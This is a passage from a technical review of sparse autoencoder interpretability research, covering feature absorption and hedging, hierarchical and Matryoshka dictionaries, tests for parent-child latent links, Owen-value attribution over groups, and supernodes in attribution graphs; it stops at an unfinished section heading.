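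A cosine of 0.12 means that the probe direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length. The second ablation therefore removed almost the whole latent and still had very little effect. On this task, nearly all of latent 1085's credit belongs to "starts with S". That is plausible because the prompt is only about the first letter. On a question about the word's length, the latent's own concept might matter a great deal.

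This is strong evidence of absorption, but only for one latent in one dictionary. The probe direction comes from labelled examples and may differ from the direction the model uses, although the loss of effect suggests that the two are close.

Absorption may also interfere with attempts to edit a model. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and raised the latent for another letter to its usual activation. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since switching off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

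### Measuring how often it happens

To count cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues define an *absorption rate* for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best single latent for predicting the letter, and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splits, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
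3. On each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating every active latent.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.

The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a range of values would work about as well. For the lead in step 4, the range is 0.5 to 3.0.

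Absorption was more common in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000, and in dictionaries with fewer active latents. Both trends fit the derivation, because a wider dictionary has more room for specific latents and training for greater sparsity increases the reward for silencing a general one. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35. The rate varied greatly between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. Dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B also showed absorption.

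The metric misses several kinds of absorption. It misses cases where several latents share the general direction, because none of them is clearly ahead of the others. It also excludes partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive. In the artificial example above, an activation of 0.22 would have excluded the case. The metric also stops working around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent on the word itself has little effect.

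For these reasons, Chanin and colleagues consider their rates an underestimate. They are probably right, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the metric indicates absorption where there is none. The rates also come from a single spelling task, so they are weak evidence of how often latents for more abstract concepts have gaps.

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for dictionaries, has a version of the metric that works at every layer. It replaces the ablation with a projection. As *AbsTopK* (2025) describes it, an absorbing latent must supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. There is also a score for partial absorption, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) gives as

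$$f_{\text{abs}} = \frac{P_{\text{absorbing}}}{P_{\text{absorbing}} + P_{\text{main}}}$$

where each P is the amount of the probe direction that those latents supply. In the derivation above, this score is exactly δ. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

The projection version takes less compute and catches more cases, but it doesn't provide causal evidence. A latent can contain the "starts with S" direction on a word even if the model never uses that direction there. It is also unclear how noisy the metric is. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench metrics and found that two should not be used to evaluate dictionaries, but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality.

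### Dictionaries that are too small

If absorption grows with width, a smaller dictionary may reduce it, but small dictionaries have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls *hedging*. When a dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, it merges correlated features into one latent.

Suppose a dictionary has a single latent. A general feature f₁ is present on 25% of inputs, and a specific feature f₂ is present on a fifth of those and never elsewhere. A latent with direction f₁ would represent the general feature perfectly, but it would miss f₂ entirely. The squared error is lower if the latent includes some of f₂. Ignoring constants, the best direction is proportional to

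$$f_1 + 0.24 f_2$$

In a trained dictionary, the f₂ component was also about a quarter of the f₁ component. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent this, because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so including it does not make the latent active more often. If two features occur together less often than chance, the latent for the first includes a negative amount of the second.

A hedged latent gives misleading scores even when it is active on the right inputs. Suppose the output depends only on f₂, which adds 1.0. With the direction above scaled to length 1, the latent contributes 0.22 when only f₁ is present and 0.28 when both are present, but the correct values are 0 and 1.0. The reconstruction error makes up the differences, −0.22 and 0.72. The general latent gets credit when the specific feature is absent, and most of the specific feature's real effect is assigned to an error node.

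Hedging and absorption differ in their causes and in what they do to a latent:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the general latent | Changes the encoder, not the decoder | Changes both in the same way |
| Requires | A general and a specific feature | Any correlation |

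The fourth row suggests a way to detect hedging. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions.

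Hedging appeared in every dictionary tested for Gemma-2-2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but was far greater in those with 4,096 or fewer. In one case, a single added latent came to represent CSS files linked from web pages, and the existing latent that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

No choice of width therefore avoids both problems. The number of active latents also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that a dictionary fails to separate a model's features if this number is set incorrectly. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that many common dictionaries allow too few active latents. Shi and colleagues caution that a merged latent isn't always a mistake, because the model itself may merge correlated features.

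### When one direction stands for a whole family

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense from the one used so far. It describes specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapsing into a shared direction for fruit, which leaves a general latent but no specific ones. The model's use of the difference between an apple and a pear then ends up in the reconstruction error, and no latent gets credit for it.

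They ask when this collapse is the cheaper option. Each specific concept has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is common to the family, rᵢ is particular to the concept, and α sets how much the concepts differ. All the v and r directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. The dictionary pays a price λ for each active latent. If k concepts are present at once, the costs are:

| Dictionary | Squared error | Price of active latents |
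|---|---|---|
| One latent for each concept | 0 | λk |
| One latent for the family | α²k | λ |

The family latent is cheaper when λ is above the boundary

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.31 for five. The family latent saves more when more concepts are present together. When only one concept is present, the family latent is never better, because it saves nothing and adds an error.

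In synthetic data, the point at which the family latent began to give a lower loss was within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. This check calculated the loss for the same two options as the prediction, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained dictionaries are a better test, and 12 of 16 came close to the predicted crossover. The other four, all with families of 16 concepts, kept a family latent alongside specific ones, which the comparison doesn't cover.

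Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-160M, using public dictionaries for the model and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's decoder directions matched the family's shared direction than they matched its members' directions. This gap should be smaller where the boundary is higher, since collapse is then less likely. They chose the details of the measure on one set of families, then applied it unchanged to new families. On the new families, the correlation between the gap and the estimated boundary, controlling for family size, was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11.

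They also replaced the members of each family with words from other families. None of 500 such randomisations reproduced either correlation, which gives p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with that many draws. The result therefore depends on which words are grouped together, not just on the size of each family. But the random groups did not match the real ones in other ways, such as how common or how similar the words were.

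The evidence for the boundary is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different test, based on how often a family's words share the same most active latent. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They attribute the failure to family size, since words in a small family are more likely to share a most active latent by chance. They developed the successful measure only afterwards. The theory also requires k, the number of concepts present at once, but the estimated boundary uses the number of words in the family instead.

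They argue that hedging can't explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they checked agree closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. This agreement doesn't rule out hedging, which changes both directions in the same way and so should also leave them closely aligned.

Finally, they added family directions to the model's activations at layer 6 to test whether the model uses them. This raised the score of the family's name by 0.0523 relative to alternatives, while random directions had almost no effect. But adding a specific member's direction raised the score by the same amount. The model responds to something the general and specific directions share, and the experiment can't determine which of them is responsible for the effect. The projection test on "short" could separate them because it kept the general direction and removed only the rest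 of the latent.

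## How do we know that one latent is the parent of another?

A specific latent can inherit a score from a general one only if someone has linked the two. A standard sparse autoencoder doesn't provide these links, since its latents are an unordered list. Researchers either look for links after training or build them into the dictionary. If a link is wrong, any score inherited through it is wrong too. For example, a latent for political parties might inherit importance from a latent for times of day.

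### Similar directions and shared activity

The test that needs the least compute compares decoder directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, linked latents from dictionaries of different sizes if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in GPT-2 Small, or above 0.4 in Gemma-2-2B. They picked both thresholds after exploring the data.

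This test works well for finding splits, because the narrow latents keep most of the original latent's direction. It works less well for a dictionary that represents general and specific features separately. If one latent represents "starts with S" and another represents only what is particular to "short", their directions can be perpendicular even though "short" starts with S.

The more common test uses activity. A child latent should be active only when its parent is, so one calculates

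$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{inputs on which both latents are active}}{\text{inputs on which the child latent is active}}$$

and links the pair if the result is close to 1. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use a graded version that compares how strongly the two latents are active on the child's tokens. If a child has several possible parents, they keep only the most similar one. They do this to make their diagrams readable, and warn that the resulting trees leave out some of the structure. A score passed down such a tree would reach the child from one parent only.

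Cao and colleagues found two ways in which unrelated latents can pass the activity test. In one of their dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, latent 1343 is active mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning". Its children under the test include two latents for narrower kinds of time expression, such as "Monday", but also latent 15275, which is active on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 15275 passes because latent 1343 is weakly active on those words too, and the test counts any activation above zero.

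The other problem is latents that are active very often. Latent 3098, in another of their dictionaries, is active on about 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Yet most of the less frequent latents with a clear meaning have perfect coverage with it, so the test counts them all as children of latent 3098.

The activity test can also miss real parent-child links. Under full absorption, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", so coverage is 0 even though "short" is a standard example of a child.

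### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, the *reconstruction condition*. Both latents must point partly toward the child's concept. Let d\* be the direction of that concept in the model's activations, and let d_c and d_p be the decoder directions of the child and parent, all with length 1. The score is the smaller of two dot products:

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

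The true d\* is unknown, so it is estimated with a linear probe trained to distinguish tokens where the child latent is active from all other tokens.

The S-word example shows how the three tests differ. As before, f₁ is "starts with S" and f₂ is what is particular to "short". If both are equally strong, the direction of the whole concept is f₁ + f₂, scaled to length 1.

| Pair of latents | Decoder similarity | Coverage | Reconstruction score |
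|---|---|---|---|
| Parent f₁, child f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Parent f₁, child f₁ + f₂ (full absorption) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated, but parent weakly active on the child's tokens | 0 | 1 | about 0 |

Only the reconstruction score separates both real pairs from the unrelated one. For latent 1343, it is also high for the two time latents and much lower for the political latent, as it should be.

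The reconstruction condition isn't enough alone. Latent 4002 is active on number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", and its direction matches the probe for the "Monday" latent slightly better than latent 1343's does, so the condition would make the prefix latent the parent of "Monday". Cao and colleagues conclude that a link should pass both the reconstruction and coverage tests. But a pair under full absorption would then fail, because its coverage is 0.

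The score also depends on what the probe learns. To recognise "short", a probe has to separate it from other S words as well as from words that start with other letters. It could do this using f₂ alone, and then the real parent would score 0.

Coverage compares the activity of two latents, and the reconstruction score compares directions. Neither involves changing anything in the model. A pair that passes both has related meanings, but the network may still compute the two features separately.

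### Nested dictionaries

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each of which contains all the smaller ones. Each must reconstruct the activation x without help from the latents outside it. If m is the number of latents in a nested dictionary and x̂ₘ the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main training loss is

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

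Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which favours general concepts.

The nesting also discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only a latent for f₁, and the input is f₁ + f₂. If absorption has reduced the latent's activation to 1 − δ, the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1 + δ². If the latent does not activate at all (δ = 1), the error at that level doubles from 1 to 2, regardless of the larger dictionaries.

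With 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary. It needed about one latent to represent each first letter, while the standard dictionary needed three. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance explained, compared with 72%), and it took about 50% longer to train.

The sizes order latents from general to specific, but they don't link any particular latents. Researchers have to find the links afterwards, usually from activity. In one Matryoshka SAE, Cao and colleagues found a pair of latents with coverage of 0.98 but unrelated meanings. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in a different training run or at a different level of sparsity.

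Matryoshka latents still mix general and specific directions. Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner levels are very narrow dictionaries, where hedging is worst, so the design reduces absorption but increases hedging.

In the earlier hedging example, the best single latent had the direction f₁ + 0.24f₂. Suppose we add an outer level containing this latent and one more, and give both levels equal weight. Ignoring sparsity, the best general latent is now f₁ + 0.12f₂, so the outer level halves the f₂ component but doesn't remove it. If the output depends only on f₂, which adds 1.0 to it, the general latent still gets a score of about 0.12 on inputs where f₂ is absent.

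Giving the inner level less weight would further reduce the mixing, but it would also do less to prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues got cleaner latents by tuning these weights, though both mixing and absorption remained.

### Dictionaries with a gate

Other designs fix the links in the architecture. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small dictionary of 16 or 64 child latents to every general latent. The reconstruction is

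$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{active}} \big( z_j d_j + \text{child}_j(x) \big)$$

where zⱼ is the activation of general latent j, dⱼ its decoder direction, and childⱼ(x) the contribution of at most one of its children. The sum includes only active general latents, so a child can contribute only when its parent is active. Training determines what the latents mean, but the design imposes the dependence between them.

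The idea comes from earlier work on how language models represent categories, which found that the vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. One of Muchane and colleagues' general latents is for marriage, and its child latents are for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

They trained the dictionary on activations from Gemma-2-2B and measured reconstruction, absorption and overlap between languages. The dictionary reconstructed activations better than a standard one and showed less absorption. To test overlap, they translated 1,000 English sentences and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the standard dictionary. These are useful improvements, but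 none of the three measures tests whether the links between parent and child latents are right, and the evidence for the hierarchy consists of examples.

Tree SAE has a similar gate, with up to four levels in Cao and colleagues' experiments. If a_c is the activation that a child latent would have without the gate, its final activation is

$$a_c^* = \begin{cases} a_c & \text{if its parent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

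Tree SAE learns part of its structure by reassigning some children during training. It moves latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents with a lot of accumulated reconstruction error relative to their number of children. This rule doesn't depend on what the latents mean, so the training loss, which resembles the Matryoshka loss, then has to align parent and child.

To compare dictionaries, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 general latents from each and counted how many of their proposed children passed both conditions. A pair passed the reconstruction condition if both latents were among the five whose directions best matched the probe. Tree SAE did much better than the Matryoshka and standard dictionaries, and its built-in links were slightly more accurate than links inferred from its latents' activity. This is partly expected because its design guarantees coverage and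 its training loss encourages the reconstruction condition, but some of its own links still fail.

A gate makes the child depend on the parent regardless of what the model does. Suppose that on some input the parent contributes 0.3 to the output and the child 0.5. If we subtract only the parent's contribution, the output falls by 0.3. If we switch the parent off and run the dictionary again, the gate switches off the child too. The output then falls by 0.8, so the parent seems to control the child's 0.5 as well as its own 0.3.

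If the gate had attached the political latent to the time latent, switching off "today" and "morning" would also switch off "Republican", even if the network computes the two independently. To find out whether the network has this dependence, one would have to weaken the general feature in the network itself and check whether the specific feature weakens at a later layer. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Muchane and colleagues report such a test.

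### A series trained together

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) learns links without a gate. It jointly trains four separate dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Every 5,000 steps, it links each latent to the latent in the next smaller dictionary whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% with the weakest matches stay unlinked, since some features may not belong to any hierarchy.

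Training then strengthens these links in two ways. A penalty pushes each parent's contribution toward the sum of its children's contributions:

$$\Big\lVert a_p d_p - \sum_{c} a_c d_c \Big\rVert^2$$

Here a is a latent's activation and d is its decoder direction. Training also randomly replaces a parent's contribution with that sum 5% of the time, so that the two become interchangeable.

In a gated dictionary, the child adds detail to what the parent contributes, so their scores can be added. In Luo and colleagues' series, however, the parent and its children are two descriptions of the same contribution, and adding their scores would count it twice.

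Luo and colleagues compared their parent-child links with links drawn afterwards between independently trained dictionaries. They predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counted mismatches. The mismatch score was 21.3 for the full method and 29.7 without the penalty. Their parents and children were active together more often than the pairs linked across independent dictionaries, and a language model shown examples of both latents in a pair judged more often that one concept included the other.

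Better agreement between the activity of parent and child latents is weak evidence about the network, because the penalty encourages almost the same thing. The language model's judgments are more independent of the penalty, but they are about what the latents mean rather than how the network computes.

The series does have one advantage over a gated dictionary, because it shows when a link fails. Children are sometimes active when their parents are not, and a gate would hide this by silencing the child. Luo and colleagues don't know whether these cases come from a fault in the method or show that some of the model's activations aren't hierarchical.

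### Is the hierarchy the model's own?

All these designs assume that there is a hierarchy to find, but the hierarchy could be a product of how researchers train dictionaries. Leask and colleagues doubt that dictionaries find *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested this in two ways.

*Stitching* adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent is *novel*, meaning it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information in the smaller dictionary and is called a *reconstruction latent*. It can then be swapped in for the latents it resembles. Testing every combination would take too long, so latents are sorted into these two types by decoder similarity.

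Both kinds of latent appeared at every tested increase in dictionary size, from 768 to 12,288 latents in GPT-2 Small, so small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that training had combined those several into one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active at once. But a dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time. Training for sparsity favours this even if the model handles colour and shape separately. "Blue square" also has two parents, so a tree that allows only one parent would pass it the importance of either "blue" or "square".

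The other test used a *meta-SAE*, a dictionary trained on the decoder directions of another dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 units on a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, using about four units to describe each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

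The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the latents have a lot in common but are not just sums of the meta-SAE's units. This breakdown describes the dictionary's directions and doesn't show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from "Germany" and "science". Bussmann and colleagues' results suggest that some of the overlap comes from how the dictionary is trained, since meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for their largest standard dictionary but only 42% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size on the same model.

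Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model's representations do have a unique set of basic features. They assume that the representation f(x) of any text x is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, a_i$$

in which aᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ(x) its strength, and at most K features are present at once. They prove that if the features occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also prove a *recovery principle*, which holds that dictionaries of increasing size recover more and more of these features, starting with the most common, provided that the number of active latents is right. It leads to three predictions:

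1. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data should share many latents.
3. Large enough dictionaries should contain both parents and children, even if medium-sized ones have lost the parents.

The tests used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26 to 59% of their latents. For principal components, which are the main directions of variation in data, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

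The third prediction concerns parents most directly. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that matched known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, the matches were best at the two largest sizes, for parents and children alike. The table shows how often the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on four groups of those words:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
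|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent splits in the medium-sized dictionary and comes back in the largest. But the number of active latents increased along with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mostly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that many common dictionaries are too sparse.

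This could also explain some of Leask and colleagues' results. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 latents to 98,304, but the number active at once stayed around 40. If Peng and colleagues are right, such dictionaries would keep combining features no matter how large they became.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues start with a small dictionary's latents and check whether they persist in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues start with a large dictionary's latents and check whether they can be decomposed. About 3,000 latents, or 70%, persist from the dictionary of size 4,096. That is only 2% of the largest dictionary, and the other 98% could still include many combinations.

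The evidence for persistence also comes only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest studying the residual stream next, which is where most of the dictionaries discussed here come from. Their experiments measure recovery (how well a latent matches another latent or a known category), not whether a model uses the feature. They also extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from the largest dictionary for one model, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. They identified these pairs by correlated activity, so the latents in some pairs may be unrelated, as with the time and political latents.

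Even if the theory is right, it doesn't determine how much a parent or child contributes. When feature j occurs only with feature i, one can rewrite their sum for any λ of at least 0:

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

Both versions give the same activation and have the same latents active on the same inputs. In the earlier absorption example, where λ = 0, the general feature (the parent) added 1.0 to the output and the specific one (the child) added 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the parent adds 1.5 and the child adds −0.3. The total is 1.2 either way, so a correct link between the two latents doesn't determine how to divide the total between them.

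## How should a group's importance be shared among its members?

Researchers sometimes define the group themselves, for example by deciding that several inputs belong together or by merging several latents into one node of a diagram. Their choice can change every member's score even though the network stays the same.

### Shapley and Owen values

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among "players", which can be people, words or latents. Players join one at a time, and a player's Shapley value is the average change in the total when it joins, taken over every possible order. The values always add up to the total.

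In the earlier "not good" example, "good" contributes 2 if it joins first and −2 if it joins after "not", so its Shapley value is 0. "Not" contributes 0 if it joins first and −4 if it joins after "good", so its value is −2. For the AND and OR gates, Shapley values are the same as equal shares.

The *Owen value*, which Owen introduced in 1977, takes groups into account. The calculation is the same, except that it uses only the orders in which the members of each group follow one another, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as two steps. The groups first divide the total among themselves as if each were a single player, and each group then divides its share among its members. Both steps use Shapley values. For the first step, *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) defines the worth of a set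 of groups R as the worth of all their members together:

$$v^{B}(R) = v\Big(\bigcup_{r \in R} B_r\Big)$$

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) divides a group's importance according to what some of its members could achieve with the other groups if the rest of their own group stayed out, so members don't necessarily get equal shares.

Suppose three players vote, any two of them can win together, and a win is worth 1. If the players join one at a time, the second to join completes the majority and contributes the whole 1.

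| Order of joining | Who completes the majority | Keeps players 1 and 2 together? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | No |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | No |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | Yes |

Each player comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If players 1 and 2 form a group, only four orders remain. Players 1 and 2 then get 1/2 each, and player 3 gets nothing. The rules of the game are the same, so the grouping alone causes the change. Grouping players 1 and 3 instead would leave player 2 with nothing.

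Player 3 matters only when exactly one of the others is present, and the grouping excludes those cases. In larger games, grouping excludes more cases. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives an example with the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. There, player 1's Owen value averages its contributions to eight combinations of the other five players. The Shapley value would average its contributions to all 32.

### When the facts justify a group

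A grouping is justified if the cases it excludes can't occur. If players 1 and 2 are parties bound to vote together, player 3 has no power. Similarly, if two word fragments never appear apart, removing only one tests the model on text it would never see. But if the grouped members can occur separately, a score of zero for player 3 hides a real dependence.

Researchers can also choose a group to suit their question. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends Owen values when several signals belong to the same channel of evidence, and gives fraud detection as an example. An investigator may reasonably want one score for the whole channel, but that doesn't show that the model combines the signals before using them.

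*Shapley Sets* derives the groups from the function by finding sets of inputs whose effects can't be separated. In the majority game, each player's effect depends on both of the others, so all three belong in one group, and the game gives no reason to group players 1 and 2 without player 3.

For a linear model, such as the sum in the first worked example, the grouping doesn't affect the scores. If scores change a lot between groupings, the parts must interact, and the scores partly reflect how the researcher grouped them.

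### How software chooses the groups

PartitionExplainer, a tool in the SHAP software library for explaining predictions, computes Owen values through a tree of nested groups, partly for speed. With a balanced tree, the exact calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of inputs, whereas general methods take exponential time.

For tabular data, SHAP by default builds the tree by clustering correlated inputs. The advantage is that the total credit for a tightly correlated group doesn't depend on how the model behaves when the correlation is broken. Users can also choose another distance measure or supply their own clustering.

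However, correlation is a property of the data, not the model. In SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, the code clusters the inputs using only the housing data. A model can use two correlated inputs separately, or combine two uncorrelated ones. Clustering by correlation is therefore a good reason to report one score for the group, but it isn't evidence of compositional use.

In images, the groups are regions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that SHAP's standard segments follow the image's axes and often cut across meaningful objects. O-Shap instead groups related regions, such as the parts of a phone, before calculating Owen values.

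Software may also stop before it has divided a group's credit among its members. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the tool often leaves credit on groups inside the tree when the number of model runs is limited, so the members of each group share its credit. Sharing works well for neighbouring words or pixels but can be undesirable for tables, where inputs in the same cluster may do different things. With unlimited runs, the tool gives the same scores as SHAP's exact method.

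### Supernodes in attribution graphs

Researchers who read attribution graphs also treat a group of latents as one node, called a *supernode*, when the latents seem to play the same role on a prompt. In the acronym example, three latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes. Merging them makes the graph easier to read and reverses some of the effects of splitting.

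The paper that introduced circuit tracing groups latents by hand, using whichever similarity matters for the claim being made. A latent can belong to a group without generally having that group's meaning. For example, one latent in the Michael Jordan group is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

To draw an edge from supernode S to supernode T, the team adds up the edges from all members of S to each member of T, then averages over the members of T:

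$$E_{T,S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} w_i \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in T} w_i}$$

Here Aᵢⱼ is the edge from latent j to latent i, and wᵢ is the fraction of latent i's input that comes from outside T. If the edges keep their signs, opposite contributions cancel in the inner sum. Suppose a supernode has three members that act on the output separately:

| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Whole group |
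|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the output | +5 | 0 | −3 | +2 |
| Equal share of the group's score | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +2 |
| Change in output if removed | −5 | 0 | +3 | −2 |

The group's edge of +2 doesn't show that one member is inactive and another counteracts the others. Influence scores are unsigned, so they wouldn't show the conflict either. The team therefore prefers groups whose members affect later nodes in the same direction.

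### What steering a group can show

Researchers usually test a supernode by *steering* it, which means multiplying all its members' activations by the same factor. In the table, switching the group off lowers the output by 2 and doubling it raises the output by 2. Both results match the group's score, so the group passes the test.

This is good evidence that the group as a whole has the predicted effect, but it doesn't show that each member has the group's meaning and contributes to its effect. B does nothing and C has the opposite effect, yet the result would be the same if each member contributed 0.67. To tell these cases apart, you have to change each member separately.

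### Groups chosen by a language model

Grouping a graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the task to a language model, GPT-5 mini. They built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, and their pipeline works as follows:

1. Describe each latent from five texts on which it is active and from the words it promotes or suppresses.
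2. Give the model the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents, and ask it to form and name groups.
3. Assign the remaining latents in batches of 50, leaving out any that don't fit.
4. Ask the model to merge equivalent groups, drop irrelevant ones and move misplaced latents.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 latents. The model is instructed not to merge latents that suppress a concept with latents that represent it, which should prevent some cancellation. But it distinguishes them using their descriptions, without access to the edges between latents.

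Patel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 100 prompts that require two steps, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model can reach "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of the 100 prompts. On two others, the relevant latents were in the graph but the pipeline missed them, and on the last, the pruned graph had no relevant latents.

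The figure of 97 counts groups with the right name. GPT-5 mini was told to take names only from the descriptions, but it also saw the prompt and the likely answers, so it could have guessed which intermediate step to look for. Steering provides separate evidence. Switching off the intermediate group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

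Patel and colleagues steered only whole groups, so they didn't test each member's effect separately. They did check whether members fit the group's description, by giving a language model descriptions of ten latents and asking it to pick the one that belonged to the group. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for groups formed from the top 50 latents, compared with 66.6% for groups made by people and 10% for guessing. The pipeline has an advantage on this test because it forms its groups from such descriptions.

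A group's members fitting its description is also weak evidence that the group explains anything. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after digits or other symbols in the prompt. Yet on a sample of 20 of the graphs for these problems, the language model picked the right member 87% of the time.

### Groups chosen by probe prompts

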